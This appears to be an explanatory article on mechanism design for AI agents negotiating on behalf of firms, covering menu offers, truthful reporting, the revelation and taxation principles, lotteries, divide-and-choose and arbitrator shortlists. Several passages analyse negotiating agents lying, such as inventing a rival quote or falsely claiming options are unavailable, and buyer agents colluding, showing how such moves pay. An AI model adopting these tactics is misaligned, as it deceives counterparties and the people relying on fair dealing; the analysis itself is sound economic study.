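# Mechanism design for AI agents acting for different principals: menu offers and truthful reporting

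## What is a menu offer, and what counts as a truthful report?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how the rules of an interaction shape its outcome when participants have private information and their own goals. Economists developed it for auctions, public projects and contracts, but it also applies to AI systems that bargain on someone's behalf. Suppose a manufacturer and a supplier each use an AI agent to negotiate an order for a batch of parts. The supplier's agent offers delivery in 3 days for $10,000, in 10 days for $8,000, or in 30 days for $7,000. The manufacturer's agent can accept one of these options or reject all three.

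This is a menu offer, a proposal that consists of a set of options from which the other side selects one. The two firms are the principals, and the AI systems bargaining for them are the agents. The supplier's agent is the proposer, because it decides which options are on the table, and the buyer's agent is the chooser. If the chooser refuses everything, the status quo holds: no parts and no payment. (Much of the economic literature uses "principal" for whoever sets the rules and "agents" for everyone who plays by them. With AI agents the word usually means the person or firm that the agent represents.)

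Negotiations like this already happen with real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude agents trade personal belongings for 69 of its employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to their humans for approval, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Corporate purchasing involves far more money. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that Walmart International negotiated over $7 billion of spending automatically, in figures from around 2023, though "automated" there covers electronic auctions as well as chatbots. The ground rules remain unsettled. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* summarises a Financial Times report that in autumn 2026 Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring a fair outcome.

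### Types, gains and surplus

The supplier's agent doesn't know how badly the manufacturer needs the parts. Suppose the buyer is either urgent, because its production line will soon stop, or patient, because it is restocking a warehouse. Economists call this private information the buyer's type. A type can include preferences, costs, abilities or anything else one party knows about itself and the others don't. The figures below are invented for illustration.

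| Package | Supplier's cost | Worth to an urgent buyer | Worth to a patient buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days for $10,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 | $9,500 |
| 10 days for $8,000 | $6,500 | $9,500 | $9,000 |
| 30 days for $7,000 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $8,800 |

A buyer's gain is what the package is worth to it minus the price. The urgent buyer would gain $3,000 from the fast package and $1,500 from the middle one, but lose $500 on the slow one, so its agent should choose the 3-day package. The patient buyer would lose $500 on the fast package, but gain $1,000 from the middle one and $1,800 from the slow one, so its agent should choose the 30-day package.

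The surplus is the total gain from an agreement compared with the status quo. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over a single good and wrote the surplus in the usual way. With price p, seller's cost c and buyer's value v, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p, so together they gain v − c. The price affects only how the buyer and seller divide this total. When agents also negotiate the delivery date, the total depends on what they agree. For an urgent buyer, the surplus is $5,000 with fast delivery, $3,000 with the middle package and $500 with the slow one.

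Price can still reduce the surplus indirectly, by changing which package the buyer chooses. If the supplier's agent had asked $12,000 for fast delivery, the urgent buyer would have done better with the 10-day package, and $2,000 of surplus would have been lost even though nobody had miscalculated.

### Two relations that can be partly aligned

Two parties are partly aligned when their rankings of the outcomes agree on some pairs and differ on others. The case has four outcomes, the three packages and no deal, which make six pairs. The supplier gains $2,000, $1,500 and $1,000 from the fast, middle and slow packages, so it prefers them in that order, and any of them to no deal. The urgent buyer agrees with the supplier on five of the six pairs, differing only in that it prefers no deal to the slow package. A patient buyer agrees with the supplier on only two pairs, since both prefer the middle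 and slow packages to no deal. How closely the two sides are aligned therefore depends on the buyer's type, which the proposer can't see.

Apart from any conflict between the two sides, an agent may be only partly aligned with its own principal. The buyer's agent might rank the 10-day package above the 3-day one because nobody told it about the production line. In *Project Deal*, where each agent worked from an interview of under ten minutes, one employee ended up with the exact snowboard he already owned. *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's report on a later trading experiment with books, found that after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic called this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, which is fair, but the agent still misordered nearly four in ten pairs.

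An agent can fail to do what its principal wants because its objective is incomplete, as well as because it lacks information. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to writing a contract. A contract can't specify what should happen in every circumstance, and a training objective or instruction can't specify every preference, so an agent may be good at optimising for something its principal didn't want. An agent's relation to its principal can also fail independently of its relation to the other agent. Two agents may be perfectly loyal and still find nothing to agree on, or be disloyal and quickly make a deal that neither firm would have signed.

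### Mechanisms and their properties

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' messages or choices into an outcome. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a communication system with a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. In symbols:

$$g : M_1 \times \dots \times M_n \to X$$

Each party *i* picks a message from its own set *M*ᵢ, and the rule *g* maps all the messages to one outcome in *X*. With the supplier's menu fixed, the buyer's agent can send one of four messages: "3 days", "10 days", "30 days" or "no".

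In a direct mechanism each party simply reports its type:

$$f : \Theta_1 \times \dots \times \Theta_n \to X$$

Here Θᵢ is the set of types that party *i* might have, and the report may be true or false. In a direct version of the parts contract, the buyer's agent would report "urgent" or "patient". "Urgent" leads to delivery in 3 days for $10,000, and "patient" to delivery in 30 days for $7,000. Each buyer gets what it would have picked from the menu. This match between menus and reports is systematic, and theorists rely on it heavily. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026), for instance, starts from a theorem that allows menus to replace more elaborate mechanisms.

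A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting when the others report truthfully:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\big]$$

The condition holds if party *i*, with true type θᵢ, gets a payoff *u*ᵢ from telling the truth that is at least as high as from any false report θᵢ′, averaged over the types the others may have (θ₋ᵢ). The direct version above meets this condition. An urgent buyer that claims to be patient loses $500 instead of gaining $3,000, and a patient buyer that claims to be urgent loses $500 instead of gaining $1,800. If the rule instead gave 3-day delivery at $12,500 for reporting "urgent" and 10-day delivery at $8,000 for reporting "patient", the urgent buyer would gain $500 by telling the truth and $1,500 by lying, so a competent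 agent would lie.

Strategyproof is the stronger property. Truthful reporting must be best whatever the others report:

$$u_i(f(\theta_i,r_{-i}),\theta_i) \;\ge\; u_i(f(\theta_i',r_{-i}),\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } r_{-i}$$

Here *r*₋ᵢ stands for the others' reports, true or false. This condition doesn't average over those reports, so a party that could see them beforehand would still have no reason to lie. Incentive compatibility and strategyproofness are the same when only one party reports, but they can differ when someone else's report matters. Suppose a haulier, who earns the same fee either way, reports whether its trucks are free. A buyer that reports "patient" still gets the 10-day package at $8,000, but one that reports "urgent" now gets fast delivery at $9,000 if the trucks are free and $12,000 if they are busy. An urgent buyer that thinks both equally likely expects to gain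 $2,500 from telling the truth and $1,500 from lying, so the rule is incentive compatible. It isn't strategyproof, because an urgent buyer that found out the trucks were busy would lie to gain $1,500 instead of $1,000.

Terminology varies, which confuses people. In *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Novikov calls the stronger condition "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". Hurwicz's original notion of incentive compatibility was also the stronger one, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Hurwicz shared that year.

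Finally, an outcome *x* is individually rational if it leaves no party worse off than the status quo *x*₀:

$$u_i(x,\theta_i) \;\ge\; u_i(x_0,\theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

An outcome passes the participation test if nobody would have done better by not taking part. Fast delivery at $10,000 fails this test for the patient buyer. The right to refuse the whole menu protects a chooser against such outcomes, provided that its agent knows what the packages are worth to the principal.

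### Equilibrium and the revelation principle

Economists predict what a mechanism will produce by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own plan. When types are private, a plan lists what a party would do for each type it might have, and each party judges its plan by the average result, given its beliefs about the others. A mechanism is incentive compatible if everyone telling the truth is an equilibrium.

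When the parties move in turn, the usual method is to reason backwards from the last move. Erdogan and colleagues ran bargaining games of two, four and six messages in which the last message could only accept or reject, so the shortest version was one offer and one answer. The supplier's agent faces the same structure. It should first work out what each type of buyer would choose from a given menu, and only then decide which menu to offer. Had it done so, it would have found that an urgent buyer chooses fast delivery at any price below $11,500, because this yields more than the $1,500 available from the 10-day package. By asking $10,000, the agent gave up almost $1,500 in revenue. Above $11,500, the buyer would switch to the cheaper 10-day package.

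There are too many conceivable mechanisms for a theorist to find the best one by checking them all. The revelation principle, which makes the search manageable, is that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise from truthful reports in an incentive-compatible direct mechanism. If the agents could reach some result through ten rounds of haggling, then a rule exists that lets them reach it by reporting their types. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, and several economists extended it over the following years. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses that direct mechanisms are a tool of analysis, not a description of real institutions, and that the researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it back into something people might use.

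The theorem depends on conditions, and *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes the standard setting. The designer commits to the mechanism, so the supplier can't learn that the buyer is urgent and then raise the price. The parties send their messages simultaneously, though Roger Myerson's more general version also covers mechanisms with several stages. The designer and participants share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of types is.

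A further condition, and Whitmeyer's main subject, is that the participants play the equilibrium the designer likes best. A direct mechanism can have other equilibria besides the truthful one. In Whitmeyer's example, two participants do well if both tell the truth or both lie, and badly if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria, but the designer likes only one of them. Whitmeyer proved that the designer must assume the participants will play the preferred equilibrium in order to replace every mechanism, in every environment, with a truthful direct one. This is a strong assumption to make about two AI agents from different developers. Some bargaining protocols break one or more of these conditions, and truthful reports may be a poor substitute for them.

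### Three things people call honesty

In mechanism design, "truthful" means only that a report matches the type the mechanism calls for. In everyday speech, honesty also means not making false claims, and sometimes telling the other side everything relevant. An agent can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

Erdogan and colleagues give an example that separates concealing information from misreporting it. A buyer hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000 if necessary. The buyer's agent needs to know the $1,000 limit to tell when to walk away, but if the seller's agent learns it, that agent knows how high it can push the price. If the buyer's agent says that its client hopes to pay $500, the statement is true and conceals the limit. If it says that $500 is the most its client will pay, the statement is false, and the agent has also misreported its type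 if the mechanism treats the statement as a report of the buyer's value.

An agent can misreport through its choice without saying anything false. For example, an urgent buyer's agent might turn down the whole menu, hoping that the supplier will come back with a lower price. It has then acted as a buyer with less need would. An agent can also lie while haggling and still make a choice that counts as a truthful report, as when it invents a rival supplier's quote but then picks the package that suits its client best.

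A truthful report requires much less than full disclosure, which mechanism design doesn't generally demand. The buyer's agent in the direct mechanism has to state "urgent", but needn't explain that the production line is about to stop, or what a stoppage would cost. Novikov and Whitmeyer both define a mechanism by the messages it allows, and a message can be as short as one word. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, treats the history of trading rules as a series of attempts to allocate goods well without participants revealing everything they know and want. Who receives the report also matters. In one arrangement that Erdogan and colleagues describe, a mediator receives exact values and constructs an agreement without passing them on, so an agent could report its client's ceiling correctly and still keep it from the other side.

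With delegation, even a sincere report can be wrong. If a manufacturer's buying agent believes the manufacturer is patient and reports "patient", the agent hasn't lied. But the manufacturer's actual type determines how much a delay hurts it, and if its production line is about to stop, the parts will arrive 27 days later than they could have.

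## Why does choosing from a fixed menu do the work of a truthful report?

In the parts contract, the buyer's agent got the same package whether it picked from the supplier's menu or reported its type to a rule. This follows from the taxation principle, by which any incentive compatible rule for one party works like a fixed menu, and vice versa.

The name "taxation principle" comes from income tax. A tax schedule is a menu whose items each pair an income before tax with the income left after it. The government can't see how productive a worker could be, and the schedule doesn't require workers to report it. They reveal something about it by choosing how much to earn. In *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies* (1979), Hammond showed that the incentive compatible rules in a very large economy are exactly those that let each participant choose from a set that doesn't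 depend on its own characteristics. Bierbrauer's *On the Optimality of Optimal Income Taxation* (2010) credits the proof to Hammond and to Guesnerie. The name appears in the title of Rochet's *The taxation principle and multi-time Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (1985). According to Novikov, Soviet game theorists independently arrived at the same setting, in which one player first announces how it will respond to each choice the other might make.

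### The proof in both directions

Take an incentive compatible rule *f* that assigns an outcome *f*(θ) to each report θ, and put every outcome the rule can produce on a menu:

$$B = \{\, f(\theta) : \theta \in \Theta \,\}$$

Under the rule, a party of type θ could get any item on *B* by making the matching report. Incentive compatibility means that no report gets the party a better item than the truthful one does, so *f*(θ) is at least as good for it as anything else on *B*. If the party chooses from *B* directly, it therefore can't do better than *f*(θ), the item the rule would have assigned.

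For the other direction, start with a fixed menu *B* and define a rule that gives each reported type its favourite item:

$$f_B(\theta) \in \arg\max_{x \in B} u(x,\theta)$$

A party that falsely reports type θ′ gets that type's favourite item on *B*. If it reports truthfully, it gets its own favourite item on *B*, so lying can't help. If the menu also includes the status quo, the rule is individually rational.

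The second half of the proof also applies to badly designed menus. The earlier rule set fast delivery at $12,500 and 10-day delivery at $8,000, which rewarded an urgent buyer for lying. If the supplier offers those two packages as a menu, both types choose the 10-day one. The resulting rule, 10-day delivery whatever the buyer reports, is incentive compatible, though it isn't the rule the supplier wanted.

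When a chooser likes two options equally, the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. With fast delivery at exactly $11,500 and the 10-day package at $8,000, an urgent buyer gains $1,500 either way, but the supplier earns $3,500 on fast delivery and $1,500 on the 10-day package. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, assume that the chooser breaks ties in the proposer's favour. Novikov says the Russian literature calls this assumption the "benevolence hypothesis", and notes that in incentive problems an arbitrarily small bonus can replace it. Here the bonus could be a dollar off the fast package. A chooser might also toss a coin between tied options. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) proves that in its setting a selection without coin tosses can allocate the same total quantities, raise the same revenue and leave everyone equally well off.

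### Spare options

Many menus can produce the same choices. Werning, in *Notes on Tax Implementation*, identifies the smallest and the largest. The smallest is *B* above, which contains only what the rule hands out. The largest also contains every outcome that no type prefers to its own:

$$\overline{B} = \{\, x : u(x,\theta) \le u(f(\theta),\theta) \ \text{for every } \theta \,\}$$

Any menu between the two works, provided ties are settled as intended. In the parts example, the smallest menu has fast delivery at $10,000 and slow delivery at $7,000, which leaves the urgent buyer with a gain of $3,000 and the patient buyer with $1,800. The supplier could add a 10-day package at any price above $7,200 without changing either buyer's choice. The urgent buyer values that package at $9,500 and would switch to it only below $6,500, while the patient buyer values it at $9,000 and would switch below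 $7,200. The original menu's price of $8,000 was above both thresholds.

Such spare options matter when a buyer appears whom nobody anticipated. They seem pointless in the theory because it assumes the designer knows every possible type. Suppose that fast, 10-day and slow delivery are worth $10,000, $9,400 and $6,900 to this buyer. A direct mechanism that accepts only "urgent" or "patient" offers it no gain, while the menu with the spare package gives it $1,400 and the supplier $1,500. Werning makes a related point about taxes. The direct mechanism in effect puts an infinite tax on everything outside *B*, whereas the largest menu needs no such sudden penalties.

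### When several parties report

With several parties, the others' reports can determine the menu. The simplest case is a second-price auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Let *p* be the highest bid among a bidder's rivals. The bidder then has two options, the item at price *p* or nothing, and its bid selects between them but can't change the menu.

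Suppose an agent's client values a delivery slot at $900. If *p* is $700, a bid of $900 selects the slot and gains $200. If *p* is $1,000, the same bid selects nothing, which avoids a $100 loss. Bidding $800 would miss a $50 gain if *p* were $850, and bidding $1,100 would lose $100 if *p* were $1,000. The agent should therefore bid the true value even if it doesn't know *p*.

*Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) applies the principle to auctions of many items, where each bidder faces a menu of bundle prices that depends only on the other bidders' valuations. The paper also measures how many bits are needed to identify a bidder's menu. In a second-price auction with whole-dollar bids up to a million, 20 bits are enough, however complicated the rivals' reasons for their bids.

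Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2026), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, give the general version, which they attribute to Hammond. They state it for rules that match applicants to institutions, but the argument carries over. Fix the others' reports *r*₋ᵢ. Party *i*'s menu is everything it could obtain by some report of its own:

$$\mathcal{M}_i(r_{-i}) = \{\, f(r_i, r_{-i}) : r_i \in \Theta_i \,\}$$

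A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each party, by reporting truthfully, always receives its favourite option from this menu. If the mechanism is strategyproof, no other report gets party *i* anything better than a truthful one does. Since those other reports produce everything else on the menu, the truthful report must get party *i* its favourite. Conversely, if a truthful report always gets party *i* its favourite, no lie can get it anything better.

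By this definition, a party's own report never affects its menu, even in a badly designed mechanism. But in such a mechanism, a truthful report may not get the party its favourite option on the menu. Consider a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. If a rival bids $700, our agent's menu is "nothing" or "the slot at any price above $700". Its favourite option is the slot at just over $700, but if it truthfully bids $900, it pays $900 for the slot and gains nothing.

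The haulier example fails in the same way. When the trucks are busy, the buyer's menu is the 10-day package at $8,000 or fast delivery at $12,000. The urgent buyer prefers the 10-day package, but the rule gives it fast delivery. Giving each buyer its favourite option from the menu that the haulier's report creates would make the rule strategyproof for the buyer and raise the urgent buyer's expected gain from $2,500 to $2,750. Under the original rule, a buyer that didn't yet know whether the trucks were busy was choosing between a certain 10-day package and a gamble on the price of fast delivery, and the gamble was better.

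A menu that depends on others' reports can achieve things that one menu for everybody can't. Bierbrauer recounts an example from Piketty in which the authorities know that exactly one of two workers is highly productive, but not which. They would like both to consume the same amount and the productive one to produce more. With a single menu, the productive worker would take the lighter workload. A rule that compares the reports can assign a different bundle when both claim to be less productive, chosen so that the productive worker prefers to admit its ability. Each worker still gets its favourite bundle from a menu, but the less productive worker's report has removed the option of equal consumption for less work from the productive worker's menu. Bierbrauer shows that this advantage depends on knowing the mix of types. If abilities are independent, the budget has to balance only on average,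 and preferences meet certain conditions on risk and redistribution, an ordinary income tax does as well as any rule.

### Menu descriptions

A mechanism can be strategyproof without looking it. Gonczarowski and colleagues therefore propose describing it to each participant in two steps, which they call a menu description. The first uses only the others' reports to work out the participant's menu. The second gives the participant its highest-ranked item from that menu. One sentence then shows that truth is safe: your report can't change your menu, and a truthful report gets you your favourite item on it. (Whether people or AI agents behave differently when they read such a description is a question for experiments.)

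Some rules already have each participant choose from a fixed menu. In a serial dictatorship, participants take turns in a fixed order, and each gets its favourite among whatever remains. Top trading cycles needs a small change to fit this form. Each applicant points to its favourite remaining institution, and each institution points to its highest-priority remaining applicant. Whenever the pointing forms a closed loop, the applicants in it get what they point to and leave. The order of clearing loops doesn't affect the result, so one can first clear every loop that doesn't include you, and the institutions left over are your menu.

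Your menu is harder to find under deferred acceptance, where applicants propose to institutions, each institution holds on to its best proposal so far and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants try their next choice. Gonczarowski and colleagues find it by leaving you out and having the institutions propose to the other applicants. Your menu is every institution that ranks you above the applicant it ends up with. Letting the applicants propose would give the wrong menu, because an institution that accepts you at first may reject you later, after the applicant you displaced sets off a chain of further proposals. Gonczarowski and colleagues also prove that no slight variation on the usual procedure contains a menu description. A procedure that contained one, and still read applicants' lists from the top down and calculated everyone's match, would need far more bookkeeping, comparable to tracking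 as many matchings as there are applicants.

You can also find your menu by brute force under any strategyproof matching rule. You run the rule once for each institution, pretending each time that you would accept only that one, and list the institutions you get. This always works, but it's cumbersome, and it doesn't help convince anyone who doubts that the rule is strategyproof.

### What the equivalence depends on

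The proofs assume that the menu is fixed before the buyer's agent chooses from it. Suppose the supplier's agent first asks how soon the buyer needs the parts, and only then quotes prices. The answer now affects the menu, so the agent of a buyer in a hurry has a reason to understate the urgency. It may then choose truthfully from the quoted prices, but it has already misreported how soon the buyer needs the parts.

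The proposer must also honour the menu. If the supplier could renegotiate after the buyer chose fast delivery, a wary buyer's agent would choose the 10-day package instead, provided it trusted that price to hold. Direct mechanisms have the same weakness, because reporting "urgent" reveals as much as choosing fast delivery.

The third requirement is that the chooser knows its own preferences or, if it is an agent, its principal's. An agent that mistakes an urgent client for a patient one ends up with slow delivery whether it reports the client's type or chooses from a menu. Choosing from a menu takes slightly less knowledge, because the agent only has to find the best package for its client. It doesn't need to know how the designer would classify the client or the exact dollar value of each package.

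None of this makes the proposer honest about which options exist. Kartik and colleagues point out that a customer can't choose a product that the salesperson withholds, and that the salesperson can always claim it is out of stock. In our example, an urgent buyer will pay at most $11,500 for fast delivery when the 10-day package is available at $8,000. If the supplier's agent falsely says that it has no 10-day slots left, that buyer will pay up to $13,000. Patient buyers take slow delivery as before. The lie can therefore earn the supplier up to $1,500 more from each urgent buyer, even though every buyer's agent still chooses truthfully from the options it sees. The taxation principle doesn't rule out this lie, because it concerns only the chooser's incentives.

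The choosers may also cooperate. Suppose a supplier sells 100 parts for $1,000 or 1,000 parts for $7,000. No small buyer acting alone gains by pretending to be large, but ten of them can place one large order and split it, paying $700 each. *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* (Hammond, 1998) shows that in very large economies, a constant price per unit for tradeable goods prevents such manipulation. Under further assumptions, it's essentially the only arrangement that does. Buyers can therefore exploit volume discounts on goods they can resell if their agents can find one another.

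### Why lotteries can help

So far each item on the menu has been a definite outcome, but an item can also be a lottery, such as an even chance of either of two packages. The proof of the taxation principle still works with lotteries in place of outcomes, but the proposer has more menus to choose from. Kartik and colleagues stress that the revelation principle doesn't justify ignoring lotteries.

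This matters in one of their examples. In terms of the parts contract, suppose the two agents are negotiating what share of next year's orders the manufacturer will commit to the supplier, with no money changing hands. The status quo is 0%. The supplier wants 100%, and its payoff rises in proportion to the share. The manufacturer has a private ideal share, and its loss is the square of the distance between the agreed share and that ideal. If 100% is the only offer, the manufacturer accepts when its ideal is above 50%.

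Adding a definite 50% to the menu attracts every manufacturer with an ideal between 25% and 75%. The supplier gains from those below 50%, who would have refused, but loses from those above, who would have accepted 100%. The supplier could instead offer a lottery with a 40% chance of 0%, a 40% chance of 100% and a 20% chance of 50%. The average is still 50%, but because of the risk, only manufacturers with ideals between 45% and 55% prefer the lottery to both 0% and 100%. If higher ideals are generally more common, but lower ones are more common within this narrow band, the definite 50% can lose the supplier more than it gains, while the lottery gains more than it loses.

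A seller of several goods can use lotteries in a similar way, for example by offering a discount to buyers who let a coin flip decide which of two products they get. Buyers with a strong preference would still pay full price, and some who would have bought nothing might accept the gamble. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (2009) credits Thanassoulis, and independently Manelli and Vincent, with noticing that such offers can raise more revenue than any menu without lotteries. Lotteries don't increase revenue when there is only one good, but for two or more, *Selling Multiple Correlated Goods* (2013) proves that the gap between the best revenue with and without them can be infinite. It also proves that no fixed limit on the number of menu items guarantees any positive fraction of the best possible revenue.

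One explanation, which *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) takes from Hart and Nisan, is that lotteries raise revenue more by lengthening the menu than through chance itself. A seller with *k* goods can price only 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty bundles but any number of lotteries, and so can distinguish between buyers more finely. These are worst-case results, though, and in the 2022 paper's own auctions, lotteries sometimes raised revenue even with short menus.

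Lotteries also require more trust. Jarman and Meisner note that the designer needs a credible way to randomise, which may be implausible or open to manipulation. If the supplier's agent draws the outcome in private, it can announce 100% whatever the result. The draw must also bind the chooser. A manufacturer with an ideal of 48% would enter the lottery above, but would prefer no deal if 100% came up.

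## What do the two sides agree on when preferences are known?

A long menu is useful to a proposer that doesn't know which type of chooser it faces. Under complete information, where each side knows the other's preferences as well as its own, the proposer can predict which item the chooser will pick and would get the same result by offering that item alone. It therefore has no reason to offer more than one option unless the rules require it. Some protocols do require it, and the details of the requirement largely determine who gains. They can also affect whether the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off.

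### A single offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied votes on school budgets and other public spending. For example, a school board proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, such as zero or the previous year's amount. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the board wants as much money as possible and knows how everyone will vote. Because nobody else can propose a budget, voters can't hold out for the one they'd like best. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that search committees and company boards are in a similar position when they need someone else's approval.

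The model also works for two parties. Take the earlier negotiation over what share of next year's orders the manufacturer will commit to the supplier. As Kartik and colleagues do, call the status quo 0 and the proposer's ideal 1, and let *v*, somewhere between them, be the chooser's ideal. The manufacturer judges a share only by its distance from *v*, so it accepts anything from 0 to 2*v*. The supplier asks for the largest share that the manufacturer will accept, up to its own ideal:

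$$a^* = \min(2v,\, 1)$$

If the manufacturer's ideal is 30%, the supplier asks for 60%. That is as far from 30% as no deal is, so the manufacturer accepts but gains nothing. If the manufacturer made the offer, it would propose 30%, and the supplier would accept because 30% is better than zero. The supplier therefore gains 30 percentage points of orders from the right to propose. If the manufacturer's ideal were 70%, it would accept the full 100% and still gain, because 100% is closer to 70% than zero is. All these outcomes are efficient because they lie between the two ideals, so a move in either direction would leave one side worse off.

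The proposer's advantage depends heavily on the status quo. Suppose an existing contract commits the manufacturer to 20%. The manufacturer will then accept at most 40%, since anything higher is further from its preferred 30% than the 20% it already has. It would therefore do better to give the supplier 20% unconditionally before the talks than to start from zero. Romer and Rosenthal found the same odd result for public spending. A large majority of voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without their approval, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

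A later change in Oregon's school budget rules tested the model. State law had given each school district a fallback budget based on its 1916 spending plus 6% a year, which was very low or zero in many districts. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's nominal spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The effect was in the direction the model predicts, although a board facing thousands of voters knows less about them than the model assumes.

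### Divide and choose

One way to restrain a proposer is to give it only what the chooser leaves. In divide and choose, one side splits the goods into two piles, and the other takes the pile it prefers. The chooser therefore always gets at least half of the total value by its own estimate.

Suppose Firm A and Firm B are closing a joint venture. Each firm divides 100 points among the venture's assets according to how much it values each one, and the firms can split any asset in any proportion.

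| Asset | Worth to Firm A | Worth to Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | 30 |
| Trucks | 30 | 30 |
| Software | 10 | 40 |

*Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) describes the best strategy for a divider that knows the chooser's values. The divider ranks the assets by the ratio of its own value to the chooser's, then adds them to the chooser's pile, lowest ratio first, until the chooser is just willing to take it. If Firm A's agent divides, the ratios are 2 for the warehouse, 1 for the trucks and 0.25 for the software. The agent puts the software and a third of the trucks in one pile, which is worth 50 points to Firm B. Firm B takes this pile (again assuming that ties are resolved in the proposer's favor), and Firm A keeps the rest, which is worth 80 points to it.

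If Firm B's agent divides instead, Firm B gets 75 points and Firm A gets 50. Both results are efficient, and neither firm would prefer the other's pile in either case, but each firm would rather be the divider.

The divider can lose this advantage if it doesn't know the chooser's tastes. A cautious agent for Firm A might make two piles that are equally valuable to Firm A, such as five sixths of the warehouse in one and everything else in the other. Firm A then gets 50 points whichever pile Firm B picks, and Firm B gets 75 by taking the second pile. The result is the same as if Firm B had divided the assets with full knowledge. A division can also be wasteful. If Firm A's agent split every asset in half, both firms would get 50 points, although both could get more by trading warehouse space for software.

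An agent that has to divide a long list of goods needn't know the other side's tastes in detail. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser also considered a divider that knows only how the chooser's values are distributed. With two goods and all values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chooser does about 50% better than the divider on average. With very many goods, the divider does 50% better than the chooser. If there are 100, the divider can put roughly the 45 it likes most in one pile and the other 55 in a second. The chooser takes the larger pile about 96% of the time, because its likes and dislikes tend to average out over so many goods. In a simulation with values clustered around an average, the advantage passed from chooser to divider at around 15 goods.

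Business partnerships in the United States commonly dissolve through a version of divide-and-choose called the Texas Shootout, according to *Symmetric Divide-and-Choose* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2024). This rule makes one partner the divider and the other the chooser even if their claims are identical. Van Essen and Wooders find that this leads to inequitable and inefficient outcomes, and they propose a symmetric version with an efficient equilibrium.

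### A shortlist of fixed length

Divide and choose needs goods to divide. When the two sides must agree on one outcome, a rule can instead protect the chooser by setting a minimum number of options. *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) studies how a union and an employer pick an arbitrator to settle their dispute. The two sides often know each other's preferences fairly well because they have dealt with each other for years and receive the same information about the candidates.

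Many arbitration agencies use a method called veto-rank. With five candidates, each side privately strikes two names and ranks the remaining three. The surviving candidate with the best combined rank gets the job, and a lottery settles ties. This works well if both sides are honest, but they may have reason not to be. Suppose one side's ranking is *a, b, c, d, e* and the other's is *b, a, c, d, e*. If both strike *d* and *e*, the lottery decides between *a* and *b*. The first side can secure *a* by striking *b* instead of *d*. But if the other side also strikes *a* instead of *d*, they end up with *c*, whom both rank below *a* and *b*.

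De Clippel and colleagues propose that one side draw up a shortlist of three and the other choose from it, with no right to refuse. Suppose the proposer ranks the candidates *a, b, c, d, e* and the chooser ranks them in the opposite order. Only two candidates are worse than *c* for the chooser, so any list of three must include *c* or someone the chooser likes better. The proposer therefore can't get *a* or *b*, and its best list is *a, b, c*, from which the chooser picks *c*. If they swap roles, the list is *c, d, e* and the result is again *c*, so neither side gains from its role.

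With an odd number of candidates *n*, the shortlist has (*n* + 1)/2 names. The proposer lists its favourite among the chooser's top (*n* + 1)/2 and fills the remaining places with the chooser's least favourite candidates. When the rankings partly agree, proposing can be an advantage. In the veto-rank example above, the first side would list *a, d, e* and get *a*, while the second would list *b, d, e* and get *b*. De Clippel and colleagues suggest tossing a coin to decide who draws up the list.

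When preferences are known, the shortlist procedure always gives an efficient result, and both sides get their middle-ranked candidate or someone better. De Clippel and colleagues proved that no procedure with simultaneous choices can guarantee both properties in equilibrium. They also proved that the shortlist outcomes are the only ones that have both properties and that a two-step procedure can guarantee whichever side goes first.

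They then tested both methods on 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 with veto-rank and 88 with shortlists. Each subject played 40 rounds with changing partners, ten for each of four pairs of rankings. Subjects earned $1 if their favourite candidate won, and 25 cents less for each step down their ranking. The table gives the share of outcomes that were inefficient or left someone with less than their middle choice.

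| Rankings of the two sides | Veto-rank | Shortlist | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27% | 18% | 80% |
| Opposed on the top two only | 9% | 3% | 60% |
| Opposed on the top three, but with the same second choice | 12% | 11% | 40% |
| More mixed | 21% | 10% | 60% |

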